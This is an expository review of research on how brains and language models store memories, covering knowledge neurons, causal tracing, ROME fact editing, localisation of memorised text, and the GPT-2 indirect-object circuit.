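Learning may also change cells other than neurons. Astrocytes are cells that surround synapses, clear away chemical signals and help to supply energy. In the amygdala, both astrocytes and neurons show lasting changes in gene activity that are specific to a fear memory. Uytiepo and colleagues found that astrocytes had more contact with the terminals of tagged fibres, about 1.2 times as much for ordinary terminals and 1.5 times as much for multi-synaptic boutons.

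Astrocytes might store part of the memory, or they might only support larger and busier synapses. The Transmitter's *Are parts of the memory trace found in the ‘astroengram?’* (2026) reports that a lack of tools has held back attempts to prove that astrocytes have a role in recall. Even if silencing astrocytes impaired recall, that would not prove they store memory, because neurons could fail from losing their support, as the finches' song circuit did.

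### What neuroscientists believe

In 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists, of whom 33 had published on engrams or related work and 279 had presented at a computational neuroscience conference. Of the 312, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connectivity and synaptic strength, as opposed to molecular details. The statement combined connectivity and strength, so the result does not show which of the two they thought more important.

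They were more divided over whether anyone could read a memory from a brain's structure. Given a perfect static record of a brain, down to its molecules, 45.6% thought it would be possible in principle to extract at least one specific memory, such as a route through a maze, and 32.1% disagreed. They also estimated the probability that a brain preserved with chemical fixatives and extreme cold would retain enough information to decode some memories. The median estimate was 41%, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%.

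Only 12.1% of the engram researchers and 7.3% of the conference group responded, and people interested in brain preservation may have been more willing to take part. One of the survey's three authors works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which supports research on preserving people after death. Most respondents thought that extracting a memory would require measuring the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules, which suggests that a wiring diagram would not be enough.

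## Where does a language model keep a fact?

Neuroscientists disagree about whether anyone could read a memory from a perfect record of a brain. Researchers already have such a record for any language model with published weights, so they can ask which weights make the model complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". Most answers proposed since 2020 point to the MLP blocks, which contain about two-thirds of a transformer's weights.

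### MLP blocks as key–value memories

An MLP block has two weight matrices with a layer of neurons between them. For the vector x at one token position, and leaving out some constants, its output is

MLP(x) = Σ f(x·kᵢ) vᵢ

Here kᵢ contains the weights going into neuron i, vᵢ contains the weights coming out of it, and f is a simple function that removes most negative numbers. If x points in much the same direction as kᵢ, the neuron becomes active and adds a multiple of vᵢ to the residual stream. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) therefore describes each neuron as a memory with key kᵢ and value vᵢ. The formula resembles the one for an attention head, except that a head computes its keys and values from the text, while a neuron's are fixed weights.

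"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" (Geva et al., 2021) examined a model with 16 layers and 4,096 neurons in each MLP block. For ten neurons from every layer, graduate students looked for patterns in the 25 pieces of training text that activated the neuron most. They found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons. One neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. For up to 3.5% of neurons in the upper layers, the word that the neuron's value promoted most was the word that came next in the text that activated the neuron most. The rate expected by chance was 0.0004%.

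But the students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, and a typical piece of text activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the top word for the block's combined output was not the top word for any single neuron in it, so a block could produce "Seattle" without having a neuron whose top word was "Seattle".

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks. They gave each neuron a score:

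score = a ∫₀¹ P′(ta) dt = P(a) − P(0)

P(z) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activation is z, P′ is the slope of P, and a is the neuron's normal activation. The score is therefore how much the probability of the right answer would fall if the neuron's activation were zero. Dai and colleagues calculated it for about nine wordings of each fact and kept the neurons that scored highly for most of them. They reasoned that a neuron for the fact itself should matter whatever the wording, while a neuron for grammar or a particular word should matter only for some wordings.

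On average, 4.13 of BERT's roughly 37,000 MLP neurons passed this test for each fact. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared an average of 1.23 of these neurons, and two facts of different kinds shared 0.09. Setting the activations of a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%.

The number of neurons is small partly because Dai and colleagues adjusted their threshold until the average for each kind of fact was between two and five. A loss of 29% also leaves most of the recall intact. When they rewrote the values of these neurons to promote a different answer, that answer came first in 34.4% of cases. It never did when they rewrote random neurons, so the chosen neurons have some, but far from full, control over the answer.

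### Do these neurons hold knowledge?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to grammar in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* Using 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ in whether a word such as "this" or "those" agrees with its noun, they found one neuron in BERT for singular words and another for plural ones. Silencing the plural neuron also made other plural words, such as "several", less likely. These grammar neurons were in the same layers as the neurons for facts, and the method located them about as precisely.

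A model learns grammar as well as facts and may keep both in the same way, so this doesn't discredit the method. The effects of silencing the neurons are stronger evidence against it. Silencing them changed the model's choice between the two sentences in at most 5.2% of cases. It also made "scattered" less likely, a word that is not plural but often comes before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons contain patterns of word use, and that the rest of the model determines the final choice.

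Chen and colleagues examined 27,610 facts and found that paraphrases of a question can point to different neurons, so the assumption that a fact has the same neurons whatever the wording is also doubtful. For such facts, the method locates neurons that reflect the question's wording as well as the fact. Keeping only the neurons that most wordings share, as Dai and colleagues did, would hide these differences.

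*One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) describes earlier work in which separate groups of neurons could each express the same fact. Silencing one group would then have little effect, even though it holds the fact, because the others could still express it. The section on damage describes similar redundancy.

In April 2026, Balogh proposed in *Darkness Visible* that supposed knowledge neurons act as routers, which help determine how the MLP block adjusts a prediction, while the fact itself comes from elsewhere. He had identified a circuit of 27 neurons in the last MLP block of the 12-layer GPT-2 Small. When he scored that block's neurons on 20 factual prompts, the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each prompt included an average of 7.3 from this circuit, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight of the circuit's neurons were in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, although a neuron that stored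 the capital of France would have no reason to matter for a question about Jupiter.

Removing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8.0 percentage points. Many neurons in the circuit promote common words such as "the", and Balogh suggests that removing these neurons leaves the factual answer with less competition.

The comparison with chance makes the result look stronger than it is, as Balogh acknowledges, because any neuron with a large general influence tends to score highly. The rise in probability is also puzzling, because by the formula above, removing a neuron with a high positive score should lower the probability of the right answer. The ranking may have included neurons with strong negative effects, or removing 20 neurons together may have a different effect from removing each one alone.

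The experiment covers only 20 prompts and one layer of one small model. In BERT, facts of different kinds shared almost no neurons. Balogh accepts that MLP blocks in the middle layers promote correct answers, but he thinks attention has already brought the answer into the residual stream by the last layer. If so, the last layer is the wrong place to look for the source of "Seattle".

### Causal tracing

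Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched all the layers and token positions of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Their method, causal tracing, is the denoising kind of activation patching, which puts a clean activation into a corrupted run. Instead of switching to a different sentence, the experimenter corrupts the same one by adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so that the model can no longer identify the subject. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, this reduces the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. She then restores the clean activation at one layer and position and measures how much it helps:

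indirect effect = P(Seattle, corrupted with one activation restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

Across 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, the noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the layer-15 residual stream at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 percentage points, almost half of the loss. Restoring activations just before the prediction also helped, as expected, because they must already carry the answer by then.

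Meng and colleagues next restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs. At the last token of the subject, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring the attention outputs recovered 1.6. These figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers together, because restoring a single MLP block had almost no effect. The experiment therefore narrowed the location to about a fifth of the network.

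To check that the MLP blocks were responsible for the effect, Meng and colleagues restored an early state while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the state in the lowest layers then had no effect, so it must normally help by giving later MLP blocks the right input. They proposed that the middle MLP blocks retrieve properties of the subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP blocks could store any fact equally well.

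### Recall in stages

The subject alone does not determine the answer, because a question about the Space Needle could be about its city, its height or its architect. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J combine the subject with the relation, here "is in the city of". They blocked the flow of information between two token positions by setting the attention score between them to −∞, which makes the attention weight zero.

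In the middle and upper layers, preventing the last position from attending to the subject reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in the prompt reduced it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the end of the prompt before information about the subject does, even when the subject comes first in the sentence.

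To see what the subject's vector contained, the researchers passed it through the model's final step, which turns a vector into a ranking of words. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive MLP blocks in the early layers reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention in ten layers reduced it by less than 30%.

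The right answer was usually not near the top of the ranking. Its average rank in the subject's vector was about 1,000, and an attention layer then raised it to first place at the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues found at least one attention layer that did this for 68.2% of questions, compared with 31.3% for MLP blocks. They describe recall as a sequence:

1. *Subject enrichment.* MLP blocks in the early and middle layers add many associations to the last token of "The Space Needle".
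2. *Relation.* Information about "is in the city of" reaches the last position.
3. *Extraction.* Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to select "Seattle" from the enriched subject.

The word ranking only approximates what a vector contains, especially in early layers, and a word from a Wikipedia passage doesn't necessarily express a fact about the subject. But the blocking experiments support the same order of events without depending on this ranking.

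Attention heads also seem to contain facts. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% of those in GPT-J, the weights of a single head linked the subject to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, these links were spread over 150 heads. Recalling "Seattle" can therefore depend on associations in both the MLP blocks and the attention heads, which makes it hard to say where the model keeps the fact.

### Deriving the rank-one edit

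Causal tracing follows activations, but a lasting fact must be stored in the weights. Meng and colleagues therefore tried to insert false facts into GPT-2 XL, such as "The Space Needle is in Paris", by changing only W, the second matrix in one MLP block. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats W as a larger version of the two-fact matrix from the first section. The key is the whole pattern of neuron activations, so ROME does not need any single neuron to represent the Space Needle.

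ROME first finds the key k\* by averaging the neurons' activations at the last token of "The Space Needle" over 50 short random introductions. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" while changing its predictions after "The Space Needle is a" as little as possible. Finally, it computes a new matrix Ŵ that maps k\* to v\* and changes the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

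Let the columns of K be the keys already in use, and the columns of V their values. ROME assumes that training has found the W that minimises the squared error ‖WK − V‖². At the minimum, the derivative is zero, so

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

The new matrix should minimise the same error subject to Ŵk\* = v\*. Adding a Lagrange multiplier Λ, a vector that enforces this condition, gives

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for KKᵀ, gives

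(Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, and therefore Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Multiplying both sides by k\* and using Ŵk\* = v\* gives

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The change is a column multiplied by a row, so it is a rank-one matrix. Nobody has a list of all the keys in K, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia text.

The formula also predicts the edit's side effects on any other key k, whose output moves by (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k)/(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*) times the intended change. C steers the edit away from directions that other facts use heavily. Suppose a block has two neurons, k\* is (1, 1), and C is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, meaning that other keys use the first neuron much more. The output for the key (1, 0) then moves by only about 1% of the intended change, compared with 50% without C.

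Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements. An edit counted as successful if it made the false answer more probable than the true one. For similar subjects, such as other buildings in Seattle when the edit was about one of them, the true answer was supposed to remain more probable.

| Method | Edited prompt: false answer ahead (%) | Rephrased prompt: false answer ahead (%) | Similar subjects: true answer ahead (%) |
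|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| Further training of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

On these measures, ROME comes close to editable localisation, since changing one matrix altered the target fact and little else. A successor, MEMIT, spreads its changes over several layers and can edit up to 10,000 facts, according to *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023). ROME worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, where the effects in causal tracing had been strongest. Meng and colleagues took this match as evidence that the model stores its facts there.

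### Does tracing show where to edit?

That agreement held for averages over many facts. Hase and Bansal tested whether it also held for individual facts, using 652 facts that GPT-J could recall correctly. Tracing placed many of them outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit. If an edit works because it changes the place where the model keeps a fact, it should work better in layers where tracing shows a strong effect for that fact.

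A larger tracing effect at a layer did not mean that editing the fact there worked better. At layer 6, the layer usually edited with ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME's results left little variation for tracing to explain, because it scored above 96% in every layer tested except the last. Hase and Bansal also repeated the analysis with three other editing methods and with other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it accounted for at most another 3.2%.

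An edit can change a model's answer without changing the weights that store the original fact, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. Imagine that five middle layers each add 1 unit of support for "Seattle". An edit that makes an earlier layer add 8 units for "Paris" outweighs their total of 5. (In a real model, the later layers would also react to the changed input.) Hase and Bansal suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that some of them happen to do so. This fits Meng and colleagues' conjecture about the middle layers, but it means a successful edit does not show where the original fact was stored.

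In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Wang and Veitch show that a successful edit can be misleading evidence of location. They studied truthfulness, which is a general tendency rather than a single fact. Earlier researchers had made a model more truthful by changing the outputs of 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, chosen because they seemed to encode truthfulness. With the original type of edit, these heads worked much better than 16 random ones. But when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads, the random heads did about as well. ROME also searches for a value that will produce the desired answer, so its success is weak evidence of location.

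### Facts that should have changed too

Niu and colleagues used the editing method ROME to change GPT-2 XL's answer for the capital of Canada to Rome. The edited model gave the new answer when asked directly, but it still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada" and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". A person who learned that Canada's capital had moved to Rome would also know that Ottawa was no longer the capital. After another edit, the model's answer for whom to see about a "toothache" was a lawyer, but its answer for "tooth pain" was still a dentist.

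They also cite an evaluation by Yao and colleagues of how well edits carry over to related questions. Editing methods succeeded on about 90% of rephrased questions but only about 50% of questions about an edit's consequences. For instance, if an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model's answer for the city where he studied should change from Dublin to Boston.

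The theory behind ROME predicts some of the failures that Niu and colleagues take as evidence that the MLP weights do not contain knowledge. The words "tooth pain" produce a different key from "toothache", so an edit made for "toothache" affects "tooth pain" only as far as the two keys overlap. Meng and colleagues had also pointed out that a statement and its reverse need separate edits.

Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, built an MLP block by hand in which each association has an exact location, but a fact such as "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" has several. The block assigns three neurons to each possible pair of subject and answer. One produces the answer from the subject and the relation, another produces the subject from the answer and the relation, and the third produces the relation from the subject and the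 answer. Changing the first neuron would make the block give a new capital for Canada, but it would still name Canada as the country whose capital is Ottawa.

The failures on consequences are harder to interpret. The model may have learned the city where Humphrey studied as a separate association, which the edit did not touch. It may also be bad at combining two facts in a single prediction, even when it learned both in training. Separating these explanations would require comparing edited facts with ordinary ones that the model answers equally well. Without that comparison, we can conclude from the failures that ROME changes something narrower than a human belief, but not whether that association has a location.

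### What remains of localised storage

Defenders of localised storage can still claim that the early and middle MLP blocks play a special part in recall when the model reads the last token of a subject's name. Meng and colleagues concluded this by restoring activations, and saw a similar pattern in models with 334 million to 20 billion parameters. Geva and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion by removing those blocks' output. Hase and Bansal also accept that tracing helped to identify the right token position, though it does not help to choose a layer.

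This claim is about a large part of the network, averaged over many simple facts about named subjects. It doesn't identify a separate location for the Space Needle's city. Huang and colleagues proved with their block that an MLP can store facts in separate locations, but they assumed that the vectors for all words are perpendicular. They note that overlapping vectors would need fewer weights, and the vectors in trained models do overlap.

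Researchers have kept looking for smaller units. The entity cells described earlier are single neurons that give access to facts about one subject, at least in some models. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) looks for knowledge neurons in a model that handles images and text, and compares several ways of choosing them. An earlier method disturbed other knowledge the least, but the neurons it chose also had less effect on the target knowledge. Choosing neurons only because they have few side effects can therefore select neurons that do very little.

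Replacing neurons with the features of a sparse autoencoder may not help much either. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds only a small difference in how easily people can make sense of the two.

An artificial edit is easier to find than a fact the model learned in training. ROME adds a multiple of the same vector to every row of a matrix, which changes how similar the rows are. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this trace to identify the edited layer, and uses the edited weights to infer what kind of relation the edit changed. Ordinary training leaves no such trace because it adjusts all the layers together over a huge number of examples.

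## Is memorised text stored separately from general ability?

Thousands of training texts can mention that the Space Needle is in Seattle, so nobody can trace a model's knowledge of that fact to one of them. If a model repeats a long passage word for word, it probably learned the passage from copies in its training data. Such passages are the closest thing a language model has to a memory of a single event. They can also contain private or copyrighted text, so researchers have a practical reason to ask whether they are stored in a part of the network that could be removed without harming the model's general ability.

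To test for word-for-word memorisation, experimenters give the model the start of a passage from its training data and let it continue, always choosing the most probable next token. The passage counts as memorised if the continuation matches the original exactly. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) used 50 tokens of prompt and 50 of continuation. GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model, reproduced 442 of the 13,450 passages. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) used 32 tokens of each to test 20 models from six families. Larger models memorised more than smaller ones in the same family, but rates differed by up to 100 times between families. The highest rate, nearly 10%, was in a family trained only on computer code.

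These rates depend on details of the test. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, first had a model predict each token from the correct preceding text, and found 6,831 passages that it seemed to reproduce approximately. Only 634 passed a second test, which had a stricter threshold and made the model continue from its own output. Requiring an exact match can also be too strict, because a passage fails if one token differs. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, could not reproduce 10–20% of the passages that earlier researchers had listed as memorised. They suspect that small numerical differences in hardware and software were the cause.

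### One exposure is rarely enough

The comparison with a single event fails because a model usually needs to see a passage many times to memorise it. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) examined passages memorised by a 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family whose training data is public. Only 6% of the passages seemed to be rare in that data, and these were mostly templates, variants of more common texts, or predictable patterns such as numbered lists. A simple text search had missed near-copies of some of these passages, and the model could complete some of the others without having seen them.

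They also inserted new passages into a single batch of training data and tested the model every ten steps. With 128 examples in the batch, the model could repeat at most about 12 tokens. Larger batches weakened memorisation, and Pythia's original training used 1,024 examples per batch. Unlike a mouse, which can learn to fear a chamber in one session, these models memorise a passage gradually over many exposures.

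A model can also predict some of a memorised passage without having memorised it. In a later experiment, a model that had never seen the passages correctly predicted about a quarter of the memorised tokens.

### Lower layers or upper layers?

Stoehr and colleagues looked for the weights involved in memorisation by calculating how much a small change in each weight would affect the loss, the model's prediction error, on a passage. Memorised passages depended relatively more on the lower layers than other passages did. One attention head in layer 1 stood out because it attended mostly to the rarest tokens in the prompt, and changing a rare token could disrupt the whole continuation. In one passage, replacing "email" made 45 of the 50 tokens wrong, although the word came about 20 tokens before the continuation began. The model may therefore recognise a passage by its rare words, in which case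 this head would help retrieve the memory but might not store it.

They could make the model forget passages by adjusting only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, while adjusting a random 0.1% did not work. But small changes to these weights have the most effect by definition, so this would probably work wherever the passages were stored. The forgetting was also incomplete. After Huang and colleagues applied the same kind of training, the model repeated an average of 23 tokens when given the original prompt, but 36 when they lengthened or shortened the prompt and kept the best result.

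Huang and colleagues doubt that memorised text has its own mechanism. They continued training two copies of a partly trained Pythia model on almost the same data, but one copy also saw new passages repeatedly. They then transplanted activations from this copy into the other. A transplant could make the other copy produce the next one or two tokens of a passage, but almost never four in a row.

In most layers, more than half of the successful transplants still worked when the second model processed the transplanted input with its own weights. That model had never seen the passages, so those weights must have come from general language learning. The share fell to about 30% in a few lower layers, so those layers probably contain something specific to the passages.

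Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, found a larger role for the upper layers. They bypassed attention in one layer at a time by making each token attend only to itself. In a GPT-Neo model with 24 layers, doing this in one of the last few layers greatly reduced memorisation but barely affected scores on general benchmarks. The effect was weaker in larger models. Bypassing attention in the early layers stopped the model from writing coherently, so the experiment could not show whether those layers also held memorised text.

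The late-layer result may partly reflect how fragile an exact match is. A small disturbance can change one token and ruin a recitation without changing the answer to a multiple-choice question. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*. They searched for attention heads that GPT-2 XL could lose without getting worse at predicting Wikipedia text, and removed 729 of its 1,200 heads. The number of passages the model could reproduce fell from 5,540 to 473. Removing 729 random heads lowered the number further, to 330, but also ruined the model's general predictions. Almost any large removal therefore seems to reduce recitation, and the search mainly determined which other abilities survived. A search based on a different benchmark chose different heads, and removing those also reduced memorisation.

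Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of models. Chen and colleagues removed attention heads one at a time and found that the layers most important for memorised text were similar within a model family but differed between families.

### Guessing and recalling

Studies may also have combined different kinds of memorisation. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, compared 54 ways of sorting passages. For each one, they trained small image-recognition networks to identify a passage's category from Pythia's attention patterns. The best scheme had three categories:

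- *Guessed* passages are memorised by the exact-match test, but the model could work out much of the continuation from the prompt, for example because the text repeats itself.
- *Recalled* passages are the other memorised ones.
- The rest are not memorised.

They then traced which parts of the attention patterns the classifiers relied on. The lower layers mattered most for guessed passages, and the final layers mattered most for recalled ones. In the final layers, the important connections ran between neighbouring tokens. The difference between layers could explain why Stoehr and colleagues found a head in the lower layers, since 54% of their memorised passages were computer code, which is often predictable. It could also explain why Menta and colleagues could reduce memorisation by disturbing the upper layers.

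This evidence is correlational, like a probe's accuracy, because Dentan and colleagues did not disturb those layers. They also left out the MLP blocks. The result may come partly from how they define a guessed passage, because repetitive text creates repeated attention patterns whether or not the model has memorised it.

Eichin and colleagues give a stronger reason to doubt this explanation, because they excluded code and self-repeating passages and still found that the lower layers of Pythia were most involved in learning memorised text. Both findings could be correct if training changes the lower layers and the model uses the upper layers to turn their output into exact words.

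### Sorting weights by curvature

Memorised text could also share every layer with general ability but use different directions in the weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for such directions using the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss bends upwards as the weights move in a given direction.

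For a single memorised passage, the curvature is high in some directions, because a small change to the weights can stop the model from reciting it. But these directions vary from passage to passage. If one direction has a curvature of 1 for every text, and another has a curvature of 100 for one passage in 10,000 and zero for the rest, the average curvature is 1 in the first direction and 0.01 in the second. Directions used for memorised passages should therefore look flat when the curvature is averaged over a large sample of text.

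To estimate the average, let *a* be the vector entering a weight matrix W, and let *g* be the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. Adding a small change εuvᵀ to W changes the loss by about ε(g·u)(v·a). For a model that predicts probabilities, the average square of this slope estimates the curvature, provided that *g* is calculated for tokens drawn from the model's own predictions. If *g* and *a* vary independently,

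curvature along uvᵀ ≈ average of (g·u)² × average of (v·a)² = λμ

Merullo and colleagues wrote W as a weighted sum of matrices *uv*ᵀ, where *u* and *v* are eigenvectors of the average ggᵀ and the average aaᵀ, with eigenvalues λ and μ respectively. They kept the terms with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest.

They did this to two matrices in the MLP blocks of layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B, which has 32 layers. The model's rate of exactly reproducing memorised training passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, and its rate for famous historical quotations fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The model also got somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, and its perplexity rose from 19.0 to 22.8. Its other abilities declined by different amounts.

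| Type of task | Share of original score kept (%) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Questions with the source text provided | 93–99 |
| Factual questions without a source | 74–86 |
| Mathematics | 66–74 |
| Memorised text | 3–16 |

In one mathematics problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%, while its accuracy on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed. The model may have memorised sums and rare facts much as it memorised passages. But Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the flat directions could also contain precise mechanisms for arithmetic that only a few inputs use.

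The separation is a matter of degree. In the input to the MLP block of layer 22, both memorised and ordinary text activated the flattest half of the directions, but memorised text did so 23% more strongly. Curvature may not be essential for suppressing recitation. The researchers also deleted the smallest components found by singular value decomposition, a standard method of breaking up a matrix without considering the loss. This reduced exact reproduction to 3.0% for training passages and 17.5% for quotations, with a similar increase in perplexity. Part of the effect may again be due to how easily exact recitation is disrupted.

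### How memorisation develops during training

Eichin and colleagues found that memorisation starts early in training, which counts against the idea that models first learn general language and then store passages in spare capacity. They tested saved versions of Pythia-1B from different points in training on 64 memorised passages and 64 others. By step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, the model was already predicting the memorised passages better than the others. By step 10,000, its top prediction was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised passages, almost twice the share for the others. The model's score on a test of basic grammar levelled off at about the same time.

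They also studied why some passages need more repetition than others. The effect of one training update on a passage's loss is

change in loss = −(sensitivity of the passage) × (size of the update) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the update and the direction that would most reduce the loss on that passage. For memorised passages that occurred more than five times in the training data, updates from other texts tended to push the weights the wrong way, especially in the lower layers. Repetition was apparently needed to repair the damage. For memorised passages that occurred five times or fewer, other updates were nearly perpendicular on average and did little harm. (Some of these passages may have had near-copies that the count missed.) The researchers simulated the updates at saved versions of the model, because they could not recover the exact updates from the original training.

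Finally, they ranked the weights by how much they had helped the model learn the memorised passages. Setting a tiny share of the weights to zero stopped the model from reproducing any of these passages exactly, with little effect on its predictions for the other passages. In models with up to a billion parameters, disabling a single attention head was enough. A head that matters for so many unrelated passages is more likely to give access to them than to contain them all. They tested the model on the same passages they had used to choose the weights, and the effect of zeroing those weights on its other abilities is unknown.

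Hakimi and colleagues tried to suppress one passage at a time, making at most five changes to the output weights of individual MLP neurons in OLMo-7B. About 24% of the passages remained recoverable in at least one of 21 attempts. As with ROME, a successful edit does not show where the model stored the passage.

The evidence supports a partly separable set of weight directions rather than a separate store of memorised text. These directions matter much more for recitation than for logical reasoning, but they also contribute to arithmetic and the recall of rare facts. Researchers have suppressed recitation while largely preserving other abilities, but they have not done the reverse, so this is not a double dissociation. The reverse may be impossible, because a model that lost its general command of language would also lose much of what it uses to recite.

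## How is a computation traced to a circuit?

In small models, disabling one attention head stopped the recitation of memorised passages, but that result does not show what the head does. A circuit explanation has to describe what each part does and how the parts connect. A correct explanation lets researchers predict how the model will behave on inputs they have not tried.

### Twenty-six heads and two names

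*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied which name GPT-2 Small puts at the end of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and similar sentences. The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. On 100,000 sentences of this type, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

They worked backwards from the output using *path patching*, a form of activation patching that changes a head's output only along chosen routes. They replaced one head's output with its value for a sentence containing three unrelated names, and let the change reach the final prediction without passing through other heads. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. They then looked for the heads that influenced those heads, and continued in this way until they had 26 of the model's 144 heads,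 in seven classes. Five of the classes handle the example sentence in four steps:

1. *Previous-token heads* mark "went" as the word that follows "John".
2. At the second "John", *duplicate-token heads* attend to the first "John", and *induction heads* attend to "went" because of its mark. Both record where the name appeared before.
3. At the final "to", *S-inhibition heads* copy this record from the second "John" and use it to change the queries of the name movers, which then attend less to John.
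4. *Name-mover heads*, also at "to", attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

The other two classes are *negative name movers*, which lower the score of "Mary", and *backup name movers*, which take over if the regular ones are missing. When Wang and colleagues removed all the regular name movers, the model's preference for "Mary" fell by only 5%, an example of self-repair.

They tested many of these roles separately. For instance, they replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences in which the names were in different positions. This did at least 88% as much damage as changing the S-inhibition heads, compared with less than 8% when the outputs came from sentences with different names in the same positions. These heads therefore pass on a position, not a name. An ordinary ablation would not have revealed this.

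### Is the circuit complete?

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with an average. The model's score for "Mary" normally exceeds its score for "John" by 3.56. The circuit alone kept 87% of this difference, and they call this share its *faithfulness*.

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out parts that the model uses, such as a second circuit that does the same job. The researchers therefore tested *completeness* by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit contains everything relevant, both should get worse by the same amount. This happened when they removed random heads or a whole class of heads. But when they searched for the heads whose removal would most separate the circuit from the model, the gap reached 3.09, almost as large as the model's original preference for "Mary". Parts of the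 model outside the circuit must therefore be able to produce much of that preference.

The faithfulness score would not have revealed this problem. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's score, closer than the 26-head circuit did, but it failed the completeness test even when heads were removed at random.

The circuit also leaves out the MLP blocks, which stayed intact throughout these tests. Removing every MLP block after the first layer made the model unable to do the task. The heads are named for what they do in these sentences, but they may do more in other text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that one of the circuit's inhibiting heads generally suppresses copying, and reports that a head's behaviour across all kinds of text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

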